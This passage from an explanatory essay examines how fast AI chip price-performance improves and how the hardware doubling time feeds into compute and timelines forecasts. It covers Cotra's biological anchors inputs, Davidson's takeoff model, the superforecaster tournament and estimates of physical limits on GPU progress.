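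A longer comparison is less sensitive to the timing of one generation. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did nine years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, or every 1.9 years using the GB300's 16-bit speed. This period still includes the arrival of tensor cores.

### Memory and inference

All of these rates are for arithmetic, and memory has improved much more slowly. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the memory capacity and memory bandwidth of machine-learning chips each doubled only about every four years. The gap is larger when price is included. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew between 4.6% and 7.8% a year, depending on the type of memory. Even at 7.8%, doubling takes about nine years. Memory capacity per dollar grew 9% to 11% a year. Growth per dollar was slow mainly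 because high-bandwidth memory, the fast type in modern AI chips, made the chips that carry it much more expensive.

This matters most for inference, the running of a model after training. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Shorter number formats help here too, because reading a 4-bit parameter moves a quarter as much data as reading a 16-bit one. As with the gain in arithmetic speed, this gain ends when the formats can't get any shorter.

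Epoch AI now measures inference separately, using an Inference Performance Index that compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6 times. Inference capacity per unit of computing speed therefore rose about 1.8 times.

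Li's totals don't contradict the slow growth in bandwidth per dollar, because they grow mainly as companies buy more chips, and they don't measure price. They also cover a single year, in which the memory and connections of the average new chip presumably improved faster than its arithmetic. Over two decades, arithmetic improved faster. The 4.6 figure is therefore not a rate of price-performance, but the index is good evidence that FLOP/s per dollar is a poor guide to the cost of inference.

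### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's sales-weighted series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. It also holds each chip's price fixed, except for the H100 and H200, so it would miss a rise in other chips' prices even if it continued. It is therefore still unclear whether the trend held in 2026.

A memory shortage may have slowed the improvement in price-performance. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. That December, an executive at Micron, one of its three main makers, called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in his 25 years in the industry. More expensive memory raises the cost of making a chip, but NVIDIA's margin is large enough to absorb some of the increase. Google and Amazon are more exposed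 because they buy their chips at close to cost.

Rental prices suggest that computation was scarce in mid-October 2026. EconoTimes reported that H100s, released four years earlier, were renting for $2.74 an hour. A year's rent at that rate is $24,000, nearly as much as the chip's 2025 price of $26,000. By Epoch AI's figures, the same performance from GB200s costs about $15,000, or $0.84 an hour spread over two years. Servers and networking roughly double that to $1.70. The remaining dollar or so has to cover electricity, buildings and the provider's profit, but renters probably wouldn't pay it for such an old chip if newer ones were easy to get.

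A change in the mix of chips sold could raise the sales-weighted average even if no chip got cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. If Epoch AI keeps pricing TPUs at what Google pays, a larger share of TPUs will look like faster progress in price-performance. But Google and Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs to other companies, and the prices those companies pay would better measure how much computing power a dollar buys.

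## Putting the rate into a compute or timelines forecast

The 2.5-year doubling time is best known as an input to the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The model estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 methods, weighing six hypotheses drawn from biology. They range from the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime to the total that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She then projected the effective compute available to the largest training run each year by multiplying FLOP per dollar by spending and by the gain from better algorithms. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports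 that Cotra's best guesses give a probability of about 8% that the necessary compute is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### Cotra's hardware inputs

In the 2020 model, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and FLOP per dollar can never exceed 10²⁴, which is 2.5 million times the 2025 value. At a constant rate, hardware would reach that ceiling in about 2078. But Lennart Heim explains in *Transformative AI and Compute* that all three components of effective compute follow S-shaped curves, so growth slows on the way and levels off by 2100.

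Cotra's 2.5-year figure predates the 2022 estimate by two years, so their close agreement is independent evidence for her assumption, at least up to 2021.

Epoch AI quotes Cotra as choosing a rate slower than Moore's law, which she took to mean a doubling every one to two years, but faster than the trend from about 2008 to 2018, when doubling took three to four years. She thought the recent trend was probably more informative, but she was reluctant to extend it over a period several times its length because Moore's law had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology.

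She also listed where the gains might come from over roughly the next 20 years. Heim summarises the list:

| Source of improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 times |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 times |
| Chipmakers recover research costs over longer product lives | 2 times |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 times |
| Economies of scale and further specialisation | 2 times |
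| All together | 144 times |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the model's rate, which would give a 256-fold gain. Transistors contribute only a factor of three. Chip design contributes a factor of six, with about three from more efficient communication within the chip and two from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which chipmakers have already done. The research-cost and purchase-price gains depend on chips improving more slowly, since nobody keeps a chip for longer while much better ones keep arriving. Hardware could therefore keep getting cheaper for some years after it stops getting faster.

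Cotra considered her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her quantitative estimates, because she hadn't interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's forecasts. She trusted her own forecasts most for the years up to about 2040.

The starting level proved less stable than the rate. In 2022, Cotra raised it from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Her original figure assumed NVIDIA's V100 at its rental price of about $1 an hour and one-third utilisation. By 2022 she thought that the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful, that big companies paid two to three times less than the public price, and that utilisation had risen to about 50%. Together these corrections multiply the original figure by 6 to 14. The 9.5-fold increase equals eight years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time, while shortening the doubling time from 2.5 to 2.07 years changes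 the result by only a factor of 1.8 after a decade.

Sales and price data for 2025 suggest that the true value lies between her two figures. At one-third utilisation, and including the cost of servers and networking, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of that year bought roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about twice her 2020 figure and a quarter of her 2022 figure.

### How much the rate matters

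For a fixed budget and fixed algorithms, the choice of doubling time matters a great deal. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or 25 years at the central rate. Most forecasts also include growing budgets and better algorithms, and then the time to reach a given gain is:

years = ln(gain) ÷ (ln s + ln a + ln 2 ÷ T)

Here s and a are the yearly growth factors for spending and algorithms, and T is the hardware doubling time. The larger s and a are, the less T matters.

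The table applies this to two cases. In the fast case, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year at the 2.5-year rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives this as the actual recent rate, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold. In the slow case, spending grows only 3% a year, in line with the economy, and algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3-fold.

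| Hardware doubling time | Thousandfold gain, hardware alone | Millionfold gain, fast case | Millionfold gain, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 17 years | 5.5 years | 20 years |
| 2.07 years | 21 years | 5.7 years | 22 years |
| 2.5 years | 25 years | 5.8 years | 24 years |
| 2.95 years | 29 years | 5.9 years | 26 years |
| 4.1 years | 41 years | 6.1 years | 30 years |

Shortening the doubling time from 2.5 to 2.07 years raises hardware growth from 1.32 to 1.40 times a year. In the fast case, this brings the millionfold gain forward by about seven weeks, because hardware supplies only a factor of five out of the million. In the slow case, it brings the gain forward by more than two years, because hardware supplies a factor of about 840.

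The fast case can't last indefinitely. Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, of which better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.32. Bigger budgets and longer training runs have to supply the remaining factor of 2.7, which compounds to nearly 350 over 5.8 years. Cotra assumed that a training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, with spending eventually limited to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once spending reaches such a limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and the slow case becomes the better forecast. The doubling time for hardware therefore matters much more to someone who expects transformative AI in the 2050s than to someone who expects it by 2030.

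### Other forecasters' assumptions

The 4.1-year row in the table comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 30 of its 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, answered each question about compute. Their median answers imply that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. Over 25 years, computation per dollar would improve 68-fold at that rate, compared with about a thousandfold at Cotra's.

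Part of the gap arises because the tournament asked for the lowest retail price of computation on a widely used processor, so gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, didn't count. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run difference to new technologies like optical computing, which Cotra thought more likely to cut prices substantially than the tournament's forecasters did. Forecasters who expected slower progress also pointed to physical limits and the risk of war over Taiwan. Some forecasters used outdated data and unknowingly predicted future prices that were higher than prices at the time.

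With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Hadshar found that the biggest single cause of the later date was spending growth, not hardware. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and spending to double only every 8.4 years. Their cost forecast was already too low by 2023. It is less clear who was right about the level of FLOP per dollar. Hadshar used an Epoch AI estimate to conclude that hardware had already overtaken both forecasts, including Cotra's revised one, but the comparison may have mixed two definitions of FLOP per dollar. An H100 bought in 2023 gave only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and the gaming card that scored best in Epoch AI's hardware study of that year reached 4.2 × 10¹⁸ only at peak speed.

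Later models often keep hardware as a separate input. For instance, users of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model can set price-performance alongside investment, algorithmic progress and the compute required. A bigger change is to let AI speed up chip design. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, says that Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both kept Cotra's way of estimating compute requirements but added the effect of AI automating hardware and software research.

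In the model from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), hardware progress depends on how much research goes into chips, so there is no fixed doubling time. In the original settings, the shares of the world's capital, labour and computing power devoted to hardware research each grow 1% a year. Once investors "wake up" to what AI could earn, the shares of capital and labour grow 14% a year. To reproduce the historical trend, a user has to find research inputs that generate it.

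Davidson's cost figures are close to Cotra's original ones. He notes that an A100 rents for $1 an hour and performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. He also warns that strong demand for AI chips could push prices back up, which a constant halving time rules out.

The historical rate is a poor guide to the last stage of this model. With inputs updated to 2025, hardware efficiency rises about ten-thousandfold in the two years around full automation of the economy, a gain that would take 33 years at a 2.5-year doubling time. The model allows one year for a new design to enter production. That looks optimistic, since NVIDIA's Blackwell chips didn't account for most AI chip spending until about a year after production began.

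### What happened after 2020

Cotra's hardware assumption has held up better than her assumption about algorithms. In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, and Alexander applies the same comparison to Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson were both roughly right about spending and the price of computation, but they ignored the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 200%.

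Cotra took her estimate mainly from one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Alexander argues that she adjusted in the wrong direction, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while frontier work still had a lot of room for improvement.

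According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic term, from 1.3 to 3.0, raises the expected growth to 8.3-fold and accounts for most of the gap. Replacing a 2.5-year hardware doubling time with 2.07 years would have raised it only to 3.8-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030, from Davidson's original median of 2043.

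Hobbhahn criticised the original model for treating the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values. That made its results look more certain than they were. For hardware, a forecaster can easily fix this by drawing the doubling time from a range of two to three years, which spreads the possible dates of a thousandfold gain across a decade.

### Whether the model rests on Moore's law

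The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model, though elaborate, essentially rested on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement becomes affordable, even one as large as the computation of evolution. Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when the compute would arrive. He adds that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption didn't matter much.

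The model's long-run results give nostalgebraist's argument considerable support. If hardware progress stops after the 144-fold gain, the probability of affordable transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78% to 34%. A limit six times higher gives 52%, and one 600 times higher gives 66%. Much of the probability in later decades therefore depends on improvements Cotra could not itemise, from technologies such as optical or three-dimensional chips. Alexander's reply is convincing if progress stays near its recent pace, because a fivefold hardware gain doesn't require Moore's law to continue for long. It is much weaker if spending stalls and the forecast has to cover another 25 years.

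Nostalgebraist also doubted the algorithmic forecast, though almost as an aside. Alexander credits him with seeing that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, even though the decisive guess turned out to be about algorithms, not Moore's law.

### Physical limits

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to date the end of the hardware trend in a follow-up to their 2022 report, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. They began with 21 chip features that might affect speed and found that two explained almost all the progress across 1,948 GPUs: the number of cores, which are the units that work in parallel, and the process size, a manufacturer's label that roughly tracks the size of transistors. Their fitted equation is:

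log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years, while process size halved every 4.8 years. Together, these trends imply that speed doubles about every 2.4 years. The coefficients make cores look far more important than transistor size, but the two effects are hard to separate because smaller transistors make room for more cores.

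The forecast extends both trends until they hit a limit. Transistors stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 nanometres, which is close to the size of a silicon atom, and about 3 nanometres. After that, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors. The lowest count in the data was about 600,000 transistors per core, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that the minimum would be somewhat above this. In a thousand simulations, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033, and progress stopped between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

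That ceiling is only 1.5 to 15 times the H100's FP32 speed. It excludes tensor cores, so it has little bearing on the arithmetic that AI training uses. The model also leaves out stacking circuits in three dimensions. Oddly, it predicts a higher maximum speed for the typical GPU (3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) than for the best ones. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu trust the forecast for top GPUs more, but the discrepancy shows how much the result depends on which trend line they extend.

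The model predicts speed per chip and contains no prices. A larger chip can be faster without being better value, and chips can get cheaper after they stop getting faster, as factories pay off their equipment and buyers replace hardware less often. Cotra expected these savings once chip designs stabilised, but they are unlikely to be enough to reach her ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. A $30,000 GPU running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for two years performs 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, about 500,000 times less. Even with another factor of 15 for tensor cores, the gap is more than 30,000-fold, which only a different kind of hardware could close if the physical limits are right.

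Evidence on the timing is mixed. The semiconductor industry's 2022 roadmap projected that chip features would shrink more slowly and level off in size around 2028, which fits the early part of the predicted range. In 2021, the writer Veedrac argued that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether three-dimensional stacking works. Price-performance for AI chips was still improving at the end of 2025, but better chip designs can keep it rising for some time after transistors stop shrinking.

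For long forecasts, a halt in hardware progress would matter more than the exact doubling time. If hardware improved at the 2.5-year rate for seven more years, to about 2033, and then stopped, the millionfold gain in effective compute would take 41 years instead of 24 in the slow case above. In the fast case it would still take 5.8 years, because it would be complete before hardware progress ended.
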